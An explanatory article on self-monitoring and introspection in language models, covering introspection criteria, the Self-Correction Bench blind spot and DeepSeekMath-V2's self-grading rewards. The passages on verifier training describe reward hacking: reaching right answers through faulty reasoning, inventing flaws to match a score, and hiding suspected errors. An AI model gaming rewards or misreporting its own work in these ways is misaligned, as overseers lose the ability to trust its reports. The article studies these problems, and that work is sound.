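# Self-monitoring in language models and how it differs from introspection

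## What self-monitoring is and what introspection would require

Self-monitoring in a language model is any process by which the model, or a system built around it, assesses its own reasoning, knowledge or outputs. Examples include a chatbot rereading a calculation and correcting a sum, a model stating its confidence in an answer as a percentage, and a software agent keeping a list of the facts it has established. Introspection is narrower. It means reporting an internal state through internal access to that state, without inferring it from text or from general knowledge about how such systems work.

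Self-monitoring and introspection are easy to confuse because both can produce the same sentence. A model can write "I made a mistake in line two" because it reread the line, or because of some internal signal that accompanied writing it. It can also write the sentence without either, because its training text contains many examples of people admitting mistakes. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how the models work.

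### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. One run of the network is called a forward pass. After each pass, ordinary software draws one token according to the probabilities, and a setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. The software then appends the token to the text and runs the network again on the result, so an answer of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred forward passes.

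Within a forward pass, the network turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current models, each layer has two main steps. The attention step carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the second step reworks the numbers at each token separately. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), explains that a layer adds to the numbers it receives and does not replace them. If h stands for the numbers at one token and F for the layer's computation, the layer passes on h + F(h). These numbers are the model's activations, also called hidden states, and they are what researchers usually mean by its internal state. They differ from the weights, which are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next.

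The model keeps nothing between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a memory-less function that maps a prompt to an answer. A chatbot can refer back to an earlier remark only because the surrounding software includes the earlier conversation in the new prompt.

Models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps before the final answer. This intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In the early experiments that popularized the technique, prompting with worked examples raised one model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 16% to 47%. Each token the model writes is added to its input, so the forward passes that generate step four process step three like any other text.

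A language model's mistakes also become part of its input for later steps. If each step of a twenty-step argument independently had a 98% chance of being right, the whole argument would be right only about two-thirds of the time. This is one reason to have a model check its work as it goes.

### Reading and changing the internal state

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. For example, they might run the model on many true and false statements, record the activations at one layer, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If it sorts new statements correctly, the activations carry information that separates true from false. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer already present in the model, and that information a probe can decode may not affect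 what the model writes.

Researchers test whether it does play a part by changing the activations during a forward pass and observing the effect on the output. One method, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. Suppose a model completes a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", but not when researchers scramble the words "Eiffel Tower". They then copy activations from the intact run into the scrambled run, one component at a time. If copying a component's activations restores "Paris", that component carries information the answer depends on.

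Another method, steering, adds a vector to the activations, so that h becomes h + αv, where v is a direction that represents some concept and α sets the strength. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) obtained a vector for text in capital letters by recording a model's activations on a prompt in capitals and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then used such vectors to test self-reports, a method called concept injection. The input text stays the same while the activations change, so the experimenter knows something about the model's internal state that is not in the text.

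### Monitoring, control and two families of technique

Psychologists treat self-monitoring as one half of metacognition, the capacity to assess and regulate one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes metacognition as a loop of monitoring and control. Monitoring is the assessment, such as judging how certain an answer is or how far a task has progressed. Control is acting on that assessment by changing strategy, spending more effort or asking for help. A student who senses that a step in a proof is weak is monitoring, and going back to redo that step is control.

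Monitoring can occur without control, as when a model has information about the quality of its answer but does not reliably act on it. Van Duijn and colleagues judge the evidence for control in language models to be weaker than the evidence for monitoring. Liu and colleagues found that work on language models often applies the word "metacognition" to plain revision of an output, which fits the psychological concept only loosely. A claim that a model has metacognition may therefore mean only that it improved its answer by revising it.

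One of the two broad families of self-monitoring techniques is step evaluation, in which the model judges the intermediate steps it has written. A simple version is self-verification, in which the model adds its conclusion to the original problem as a given and checks whether the result agrees with the question as posed. Often a separate program, called a harness, runs the procedure by calling the same model with one prompt to generate steps and another to criticise them. Van Duijn and colleagues note that it is debatable in such cases whether the model or the harness does the reflecting.

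The other family uses a knowledge-state model, which is an explicit estimate or record of what the system knows, does not know or believes. It may be a number, such as the estimated probability that the model can answer a given question, or a file outside the network. A file can be useful in board games, for example. When a model plays a game against itself in text, pieces tend to appear or vanish between moves, and the model gives plausible reasons for moves that do not fit the board. A harness can store the position and put it in the prompt at every turn, so that the model always has the current board. People can also read the file, which is much easier than inspecting activations.

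A model can evaluate its steps only after it has written some. It can estimate what it knows before writing anything, and that estimate can lead it to look something up or decline to answer. Techniques of either kind may or may not involve introspection, depending on the evidence they use.

### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey proposes that a model demonstrates introspective awareness when its description of some aspect of its internal state meets four criteria. Other researchers have adopted these criteria, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses all four as its definition.

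The first requirement is that the description be accurate. A model fails it if it claims to know a fact that it cannot produce.

Grounding means that the description causally depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description. When a model calls itself "a transformer-based language model," the description is accurate but ungrounded, because the model learned the phrase in training and does not inspect its own architecture to produce it.

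Internality requires the state to influence the description through a route inside the network, not through text the model has already produced. Suppose a user has tricked a model into ignoring its safety training, and the model notices this from the strange answers it gave earlier in the conversation. Its conclusion is accurate, and it is also grounded, since the answers would have been ordinary without the trick. But it fails the internality requirement because the model worked out its condition by reading its own output.

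Metacognitive representation is the subtlest of the four. The model's description of its state must come from an internal representation that it is in that state, not from translating the state directly into words. In Lindsey's example, an experimenter pushes a model's activations towards the word "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer to that question would, and the push then makes "love" the next word. The finished sentence is true, but the model could have produced it without first representing that it was thinking about love.

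This last criterion is the hardest to test, and Lindsey concedes that the experiments offer only indirect evidence for it. Lindsey asks the model a question it cannot answer just by repeating the injected concept, such as whether it notices an unexpected thought. Injecting "love" makes the model more likely to say "love", but it should not make the model more likely to say "yes". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials under the best settings. The criteria allow for this partial success, since a system may have introspective awareness of only some of its states, and only in some contexts.

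### Why rereading a trace is weak evidence

Internality matters most for reasoning traces. Suppose a model writes "17 × 24 = 398" in its second step and, three steps later, writes "Wait, that should be 408." The correction is right, but the evidence for it was already in the text, so a teacher or a different model reading the same text could have found the error. The correction therefore gives no reason to think that the model had access to whatever produced 398. Lindsey calls this kind of ability pseudo-introspective, while granting that it is important and useful in practice.

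When a transformer rereads its trace, however, its attention steps draw on the activations at earlier tokens as well as on the tokens themselves. Those activations might hold information that a reader without the same network could not get from the text, such as a sign that 398 was a close call among several candidates. A self-correction could draw on this information, so self-correction is compatible with introspection but is not evidence of it. Better evidence would come from showing that the model finds errors that an equally capable outside reader misses, or from changing the activations while keeping the text fixed and seeing whether the model's verdict changes.

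### Privileged access and second-order computation

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) draw on research into human metacognition to propose two conditions they regard as necessary for introspection in a strong sense.

Privileged access requires a report to depend on features of the hidden states that cannot be recovered from the input alone. It complements internality, which excludes inference from the model's own output. For example, a model might predict that it will fail a question about the population of an obscure medieval village. The prediction may well be correct, but anyone who reads the question could make it, because obscure questions are hard for everybody. Concept injection meets the condition by design, because the prompt doesn't reveal which concept the experimenter injected.

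Second-order computation means that the report must come from processing that represents facts about the system's own representations, in addition to the processing that handles the task. Using hidden states is not enough, because every computation in a language model uses them. Singh and colleagues point out that a model uses its hidden states to classify a film review as positive, and nobody concludes that it is introspecting on its representation of sentiment.

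They explain the further requirement by comparing transformers to computer programs. An ordinary program uses values in memory, for instance by adding two numbers. A reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values, such as their data types, and act on the descriptions. Transformers always use their hidden states in the ordinary way, but it is an open question whether they also represent those states, as a reflective program represents its values.

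Accurate reports cannot show whether a model represents its internal state as a state. Suppose an injection increases the norm of a hidden state, meaning the overall size of its numbers. A mechanism that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the norm passes a threshold could then detect injections reliably. It would have a real causal link to the internal state and would meet the condition of privileged access. But, like a smoke alarm, it would not represent the state as a state. This also weakens Lindsey's indirect argument, because such a mechanism would output "yes" on injection trials and "no" on control trials, just as a genuine monitor would.

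Singh and colleagues suggest three things that would be better evidence of introspection. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Other processes in the model should use it as information about the model's processing, for example to hedge an answer. And experimenters should be able to separate it from its usual cue, which for the threshold rule would mean testing high norms without an injection and injections without a high norm. They offer no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. The condition is therefore hard to use, and a failure to establish it may reflect the limits of the available methods as much as the limits of the model. Lindsey's claims are explicitly functional, and Singh and colleagues do not accuse Lindsey of asserting the strong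 notion, but they object that the phrase "introspective awareness" could lead readers to assume it.

### The dispute over the word

An older disagreement about what introspection is in people underlies these conditions. Inner-sense views hold that the mind scans its own states much as perception scans the world. Higher-order views hold that introspection consists of thoughts about one's other thoughts. Both involve representations of one's own representations, and Singh and colleagues criticize claims of this type. The philosopher Peter Carruthers instead defends an inferential view, which holds that people learn about their own minds through the same kind of interpretation they apply to others. If he is right, a model that reads its own trace and draws conclusions about itself is doing something closer to what people do than the internality criterion suggests.

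In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) offer what they call a lightweight account of introspection, which draws on the inferential tradition. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the two. They apply the account to two examples from Google's Gemini models. In one, the model wrote a short poem about elephants and said its creative process included reading the poem aloud several times. The model had no means of doing that, and they conclude that the description most likely imitates what human writers report.

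The other example concerns the sampling temperature. The model cannot read this setting directly, and training data cannot reveal its value in a particular conversation. With the temperature set low, Gemini estimated that it was "relatively low", explaining that its recent responses had been consistent and showed little creativity. With the same prompt and a high temperature, it gave no accurate report. Comșa and Shanahan count the successful estimate as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature shaped the text and the text shaped the estimate. The estimate clearly fails Lindsey's internality criterion. Both sides can accept that the causal path ran through the model's own output, but they disagree about whether such a path counts as introspection.

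In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that the lightweight account leaves out what is essential to introspection. Her broadest objection is that introspection needs a subject who persists throughout. A language model writes a conversation through separate processing events, possibly in different data centres, and she sees nothing in it that resembles a person's psychological continuity. She compares its self-reports to the diary of a fictional character, which can be rich in detail even though the character who supposedly wrote it doesn't exist.

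She also objects to the kind of information involved. When I introspect that I am in pain, I cannot be right about the pain and wrong about whose pain it is. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. A temperature estimate based on a page of text lacks this immunity, because the same page could support the same judgment about another system. Even if neither objection succeeds, she argues, the lightweight account covers so much ordinary self-regulation in complex systems that the concept of introspection loses its explanatory power.

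Her objection about information fits well with the internality criterion. Her objection about the missing subject is different, because if it is correct, no current language model introspects, whatever the experiments find. But experiments can still address whether a given report came through the network's internal state or through earlier text, which matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the report.

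Human introspection is unreliable, so perfect self-knowledge would be the wrong standard for a model. In work published in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a plausible account of one's own processing that does not come from that processing. Some apparently successful introspection also rests on shallow cues. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that people judge how well they have memorised something partly by how familiar it feels, without consulting the memory itself. A model that misreports one of its states may still report another by drawing on the state itself, and a correct report may be a confabulation that happens to be right.

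## The same error in the model's own words and in a user's

The most direct way to make a model check its work is to ask it to. Researchers tried several versions of this in 2022 and 2023. It worked well for improving dialogue and code, but much less well for finding mistakes in reasoning.

### Prompted self-checking in 2022 and 2023

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, had a model check its answers by working backwards from them. The model generates several candidate answers to a problem, then hides one of the problem's numbers and tries to recover it from each candidate. Suppose Jackie has 10 apples, Adam has 8, and the question is how many more Jackie has. With the 10 hidden, the correct answer "2" leads back to 10, but the mistaken answer "18" leads to 26. The procedure repeats this several times for each number and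 keeps the candidate that most often recovers the hidden number.

Backward verification raised one GPT-3-era model's score on the GSM8K school math problems from 60.8% to 65.1%. A simpler method, taking a majority vote among several candidate answers, reached 78.0% without any checking. Adding backward verification to the vote raised the score only to 78.3%.

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes a draft, gives feedback on it, and uses the feedback to revise it, for up to four rounds. This process improved results by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. On math problems, the gain was between 0 and 0.2 points because the models rarely noticed their errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of the math cases. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source told the model that its answer was incorrect.

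Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-correction on reasoning problems without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds of review. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Some earlier studies had reported large gains, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop reviewing, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. Without that stopping rule, GPT-3.5 changed right answers on GSM8K to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

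Those figures are for models from 2023. Some newer models improve when they review their answers, though they still introduce errors. In *SIRIS* (2026), models judged whether the recommendations of a flawed simulation still held, then reviewed their own choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, so its total number of errors stayed about the same.

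None of this explains why a model misses an error. It might be unable to recognise the error, or it might be able to but never check for it.

### Self-Correction Bench

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these explanations by putting the same error in two places. Chat models receive a conversation as one text, with markers that show who wrote each part, so an experimenter can write the beginning of the model's turn and let the model continue. In Tsui's example, the question was what 1 + 1 is, and the statement "The answer is 3" was placed either in the model's turn or in the user's message. The model ended its turn without comment when the error was in its own turn, but objected and gave the answer as 2 when the error was in the user's message.

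The benchmark has three sets of errors:

- SCLI5, short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5", has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. The wrong answers are off by one or pick the wrong one of two numbers.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school math problems. GPT-4.1 introduced one mistake into each solution, such as a misread question, a bad plan or a slip in calculation, and carried it through to a wrong answer.
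- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder math problems with faulty solutions that a language model really produced. In one of them, a seating puzzle, the solution counts 60 ways to order five people in a row of seats when there are 120.

Tsui ran 14 models with publicly available weights, from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Phi and Mistral families. All were non-reasoning models, or models with their reasoning mode switched off, so they did not write a long reasoning trace before answering. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each response ended at the correct answer. Tsui then calculated what he calls the self-correction blind spot:

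blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on own error ÷ accuracy on user's error)

Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 28% of cases when the error is in its own turn and in 80% when the error is in the user's message. The ratio is 0.35, so the blind spot is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. On at least 52 of every 100 questions, the model is right only when the error is in the user's message. A blind spot of 0 means the error's position makes no difference, and a negative one means the model does better with errors in its own turn.

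The average blind spot was 64.5%. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models on each dataset and the effect of adding the word "Wait" after the error.

| Dataset | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, recovered from 0.4%.

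Outsiders can't write the start of a reply for most commercial models, but Tsui could test two older Claude models. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4's gap was largest on the easiest questions. Lack of knowledge can't explain that gap, because the model reached the right answer 99.7% of the time after a user's error and 42.7% of the time after its own.

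The two conditions also differ in where the error falls in the conversation. When a user's message ends with "The answer is 3", the model has to begin a reply, which is a natural place for a correction. But when the same sentence ends a passage in the model's own turn, the answer looks finished, and the most likely continuation may be to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the role label from the position in the conversation, so he limits his claims to "conversational role".

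### What sets off a correction

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. "Wait" doesn't indicate where the mistake is or what the right answer would be, so the models must already have been able to find both. It does hint that something is wrong, and every item in the benchmark contains an error, so a model that doubted everything it wrote would also score well. The experiments of Huang and colleagues show that such doubt can lead a model to abandon a right answer.

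Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. He counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in datasets that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. In five ordinary datasets the median example contained none. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. People who write example answers for training generally submit a version with the errors already removed, so the training data rarely shows someone making a mistake and then fixing it.

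To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that contained corrections. The blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Over 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, yet the model improved on math errors, which suggests that it learned a general habit rather than new facts. On GSM8K-SC, its accuracy after its own errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its accuracy after users' errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which accounts for a small part of the reduction because the blind spot is a ratio.

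Tsui also looked for the difference between the conditions inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. He recorded the activations at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's message. Averaging the differences gave a vector that he calls the conversational-role direction:

d = average of (h for own error − h for user's error)

He then left the error in the model's turn and subtracted a multiple of d from the activations at that token, which pushed them towards the state a user's error produces. At a strength of 3, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K-SC rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random vector of the same size left it at 1.9%, and adding d instead of subtracting it lowered accuracy to zero. The vector came from GSM8K-SC but also worked on the other datasets, except for Qwen on SCLI5, where the blind spot was already small. At a strength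 of 5, Llama occasionally produced the marker that opens a new assistant turn before correcting itself, as though the text before it had been a user's message.

This is good evidence that the network's representation of who is speaking affects whether it corrects an error, but that representation is only part of the explanation. Steering at that strength brought Llama to 25.8%, well short of the 65.2% it reached on users' errors. Tsui also found that "Wait" hardly moved the activations along the conversational-role direction. The word seems to prompt corrections in some other way, perhaps because a correction so often follows it in ordinary text.

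### Naming an error and getting the answer right

A follow-up experiment used finer distinctions between role labels. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed a false claim such as "5 × 16 = 96" among an agent's own thoughts and asked the agent to check its reasoning. In other runs, they presented the same claim, word for word, as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. They counted a success only when the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

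Models flagged the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it had an outside label, in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Repetition alone does not explain this. When Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside the agent's thoughts, Qwen2.5 72B flagged it less than 7 points more often, a difference that could be due to chance in samples of 30 problems. Labelling the claim as memory raised the rate from 16.7% to 70.0%.

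The models' final answers, however, barely changed. Many models had recalculated and reached the right result without mentioning the false claim. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could check the claim but didn't treat their own thinking as something they could point to and reject. This qualifies Tsui's result, because his models had no instruction to check anything and their final answers suffered. An instruction to audit seems to prompt the recalculation, and the role label mostly affects whether the model reports the mistake. Such reports still matter to a person who reads the trace to see what went wrong.

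### Planted errors and natural ones

All of these experiments use planted errors. This makes sense because a model's own mistakes tend to be on questions it finds hard, and it may fail to point them out simply because it lacks the knowledge to recognize them. But the experiments don't show how many of its real mistakes a model could have caught.

Tsui tested this on errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected. When he showed each model its own error as though a user had written it, the model reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the problems. Qwen2.5 7B recovered from 89.5% of the planted GSM8K-SC errors in users' messages, but from only 6.4% of its own errors on a set of math problems that included olympiad questions. Without the olympiad-level problems, the figure rose to 12.5%.

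Tsui treats the 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model knew enough to catch. Even that may be slightly too high, since a second attempt at a question sometimes succeeds by luck. For the remaining errors, nobody can tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or the new label failed to bring it out. The 64.5% therefore measures how much the placement of an error matters when the model can usually recognise the error, not how many everyday mistakes a model could fix if prompted.

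Training experiments point to the same gap. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models on reasoning with planted mistakes followed by corrections. The models recognised planted mistakes well but were much worse at recognising and correcting mistakes in their own output, even though the two kinds closely resembled each other.

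Planted text can also differ from a model's own text in ways unrelated to the error. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that when models' reasoning traces were altered partway through, changes in style as well as content could impair recovery. Unfamiliar wording could therefore explain some of the blind spot. However, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found that a range of openly available models, including models without special training for long reasoning, often corrected planted errors in their reasoning within a single response.

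### Reasoning models

Models trained to write long reasoning traces had small, and sometimes negative, blind spots on Tsui's benchmark. The clearest comparison comes from Qwen3 models, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off. After errors in its own turn, Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5% accuracy with the mode off and 89.4% with it on. Adding "Wait" with the mode off raised accuracy to 79.3%.

A model can reach the right final answer without correcting an error in its reasoning, though. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic mistakes in the reasoning traces of four models and scored the trace's conclusion separately from the final answer. Three were smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On the school math problems, they corrected the mistake in the trace less than 6% of the time. In 55% to 78% of cases,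 the trace ended at a wrong conclusion but the final answer was right. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected 42.7% of the mistakes in the trace.

The models may have ignored the trace and solved the problem again while writing the answer. When Phan and colleagues hid the original question and left only the faulty trace, the silent corrections continued. This doesn't rule out that explanation, because a trace can repeat much of the question. Phan and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that separates runs with silent corrections from ordinary ones. Pushing Qwen3-4B's activations along this direction raised accuracy on planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to just over 50%.

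Here too, the results were different for natural errors. When these models reached a wrong conclusion in their own traces on the same kind of problem, the reported figures imply that their final answer was right only about 5% to 11% of the time. These results suggest that reasoning models are much better at recovering from mistakes they would not have made than from their own.

### A competing explanation

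Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, explain the blind spot mathematically rather than through training data and roles. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's hidden state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model keeps writing. The matrices J₁, J₂ and so on describe how a small change in the hidden state at one step alters the state at the next, and their product F describes how the disturbance changes over the whole text. The spectral radius of F, ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. When ρ is below 1, applying F repeatedly makes a disturbance die away.

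Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1. They argue that a persistent disturbance shifts the model's own predictions so much that the error no longer stands out. An error in a user's message, however, arrives as fixed text, so the model can judge it from outside. For ordinary text models, they report ρ between 1.08 and 1.42 and blind spots of 61% to 70%. For models trained by reinforcement learning, they report ρ between 0.74 and 0.91 and blind spots of 8% to 14%.

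The correlation would be interesting if it held up, but the theory has serious problems. It assumes that the hidden state at each step is the previous state plus an update. Transformers work that way from layer to layer, but not from one token to the next. The theory also doesn't fit the experiment it is meant to explain. In Tsui's benchmark, the error is fixed text that the model never generated in either condition, so no internal disturbance produced it.

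Petrova and Vejsiu's account of "Wait" is weaker still. They say a word sets off a correction if its relative effect on the hidden state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), but their proof derives this quantity as an upper limit on the effect and then states it as a lower one. For ρ = 1.31, their measured value for a Llama model with a blind spot, the threshold is about −0.13, so any word would exceed it. They concede that the threshold is vacuous when ρ is 1 or more, and they match the "Wait" result by using ρ = 0.95, but their own theorem implies that at this value there is no blind spot for "Wait" to remove. Tsui's account leaves the effect of "Wait" partly unexplained, but interventions support it, since both the extra training and the steering changed the behavior they were supposed to change.

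### An ability that goes unused

These corrections can be accurate, but they do not meet the internality and privileged-access requirements for introspection, because the evidence of the error is in the text. The conversational-role direction is an internal state, but Tsui read it from the activations, and the models did not report it.

Self-Correction Bench isolates a failure that the 2023 experiments could not. A model can have everything it needs to find an error and still continue as if nothing were wrong, because nothing prompts it to check. Attributing the error to a user, adding one word, or giving the model some practice at correcting mistakes can be enough to prompt a check. A model's failure to object to a step is therefore poor evidence that it would judge the step correct if asked. For most of the natural errors Tsui tested, however, attributing the error to a user was not enough.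 Those errors may require a model that knows more or a check that does not depend on the model.

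## A model trained to grade its own proofs

Prompting a model to check its work helps only if the model can recognise its errors. In November 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model trained to recognise errors in its own mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2* how they taught it to write a proof, list the proof's flaws and score it.

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. In mathematics, the rule usually compares the model's final answer with the known one, so a model can earn the reward by reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning. The rule also doesn't work for problems that ask only for a proof, because there is no final answer to compare. DeepSeek therefore trained a grader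 that could read an entire proof.

### The verifier and the meta-verifier

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or gap. The verifier is a language model that reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then writes an analysis of any flaws and ends with a score. Its reward during training was:

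verifier reward = format × score match

score match = 1 − |s′ − s|

Format is 1 if the response contains an analysis and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. If the mathematicians' score for a proof, s, is 0.5 and the verifier's score, s′, is 0, the score match is 0.5.

This reward depends on the score but not on the reasons for it. Suppose a proof divides by x − y without ruling out that x equals y, and the mathematicians give it 0 for that. A verifier that misses this error but reports a nonexistent arithmetic slip will also give 0 and earn the full reward. Anyone who used its analysis to repair the proof would work on the wrong step.

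Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians rate the verifier's analyses as well, and trained a meta-verifier to predict the ratings. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the analysis. It checks whether the flaws named in the analysis exist and whether they justify the score. An analysis gets 0 if every flaw it names is spurious and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if all of them are real, the score fits them and the wording is accurate. This rating became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

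verifier reward = format × score match × analysis quality

Because the factors multiply, a correct score supported only by invented flaws now earns no reward. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate. However, the meta-verifier measured that quality, and the verifier had trained on its ratings, so some of the gain could reflect habits that the meta-verifier rewards and a mathematician would not.

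The meta-verifier checks whether the flaws an analysis reports are real, but doesn't check for flaws it missed. It is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no flaws as reasonable on that point, even if the proof contains obvious errors. A verifier that overlooks a flaw loses reward only through the score match.

### Rewarding an honest self-evaluation

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train a generator to write proofs that the verifier scores highly. The generator could improve a proof when the verifier identified what was wrong. But when they asked it to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. This resembles the self-correction blind spot, although here the model was explicitly told to evaluate its work.

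They changed the reward so that the generator had to write an evaluation after each proof, in the verifier's format, and earned credit for both parts:

generator reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-evaluation)

self-evaluation = score match × analysis quality

The proof score is the score the verifier gives the proof. The score match compares that score with the one the generator gave its own proof, and the analysis quality is the meta-verification rating. The table shows the generator's reward in six situations, assuming the format is correct.

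| Verifier's score | Generator's evaluation of its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives itself 1 and names no flaw | 0 |
| 0 | Gives itself 0 and names the real flaw | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | Gives itself 1 and names no flaw | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Gives itself 0.5 and names the real flaw | 0.62 |
| 1 | Gives itself 0 and invents a flaw | 0.76 |
| 1 | Gives itself 1 and names no flaw | 1.00 |

In the third row, for example, the proof contributes 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38. The self-evaluation contributes 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12, because the generator's score is half a point too high. Scoring the flawed proof accurately would raise the second figure to 0.24. A correct proof always receives a higher reward than a flawed one, so the generator increases its reward most by fixing a flaw before it submits the proof.

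The formula does not always favour admitting a doubt, however. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being fatally flawed and is otherwise perfect, and the generator has an even chance of identifying the flaw if there is one. Giving itself 0 and naming its best guess earns an average self-evaluation reward of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Giving itself 1 earns 0.40, because an evaluation that names no flaws passes meta-verification automatically. The reward therefore encourages a model to admit flaws it can locate, but can discourage the model from reporting a suspected flaw it can't locate.

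As the generator improved, its errors became harder for the verifier to find, and labelling new proofs by hand took longer. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by running the verifier many times on each proof and using meta-verification to check any flaws it reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine flaw, the proof received a score of 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

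### Competition results

In the final model, one network both writes proofs and grades them. For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues had it write 64 proofs and evaluate each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the criticisms from those evaluations. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 evaluations or after 16 rounds of revision.

Mathematicians marked the model's highest-scoring proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. It also reached gold-medal level on China's 2024 national olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human entrant scored 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real flaws in its proof.

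These scores come from the whole system, so they don't show how much the self-evaluation reward contributed. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) later trained NVIDIA's Nemotron model with a reward largely copied from DeepSeek's, but they set the weight on self-evaluation to zero. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. It still relied heavily on model graders, and one of its three models had learned from example proofs that included self-evaluations. But evidently a generator can reach this level without being directly rewarded for judging its own work.

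### Overconfidence after ordinary reinforcement learning

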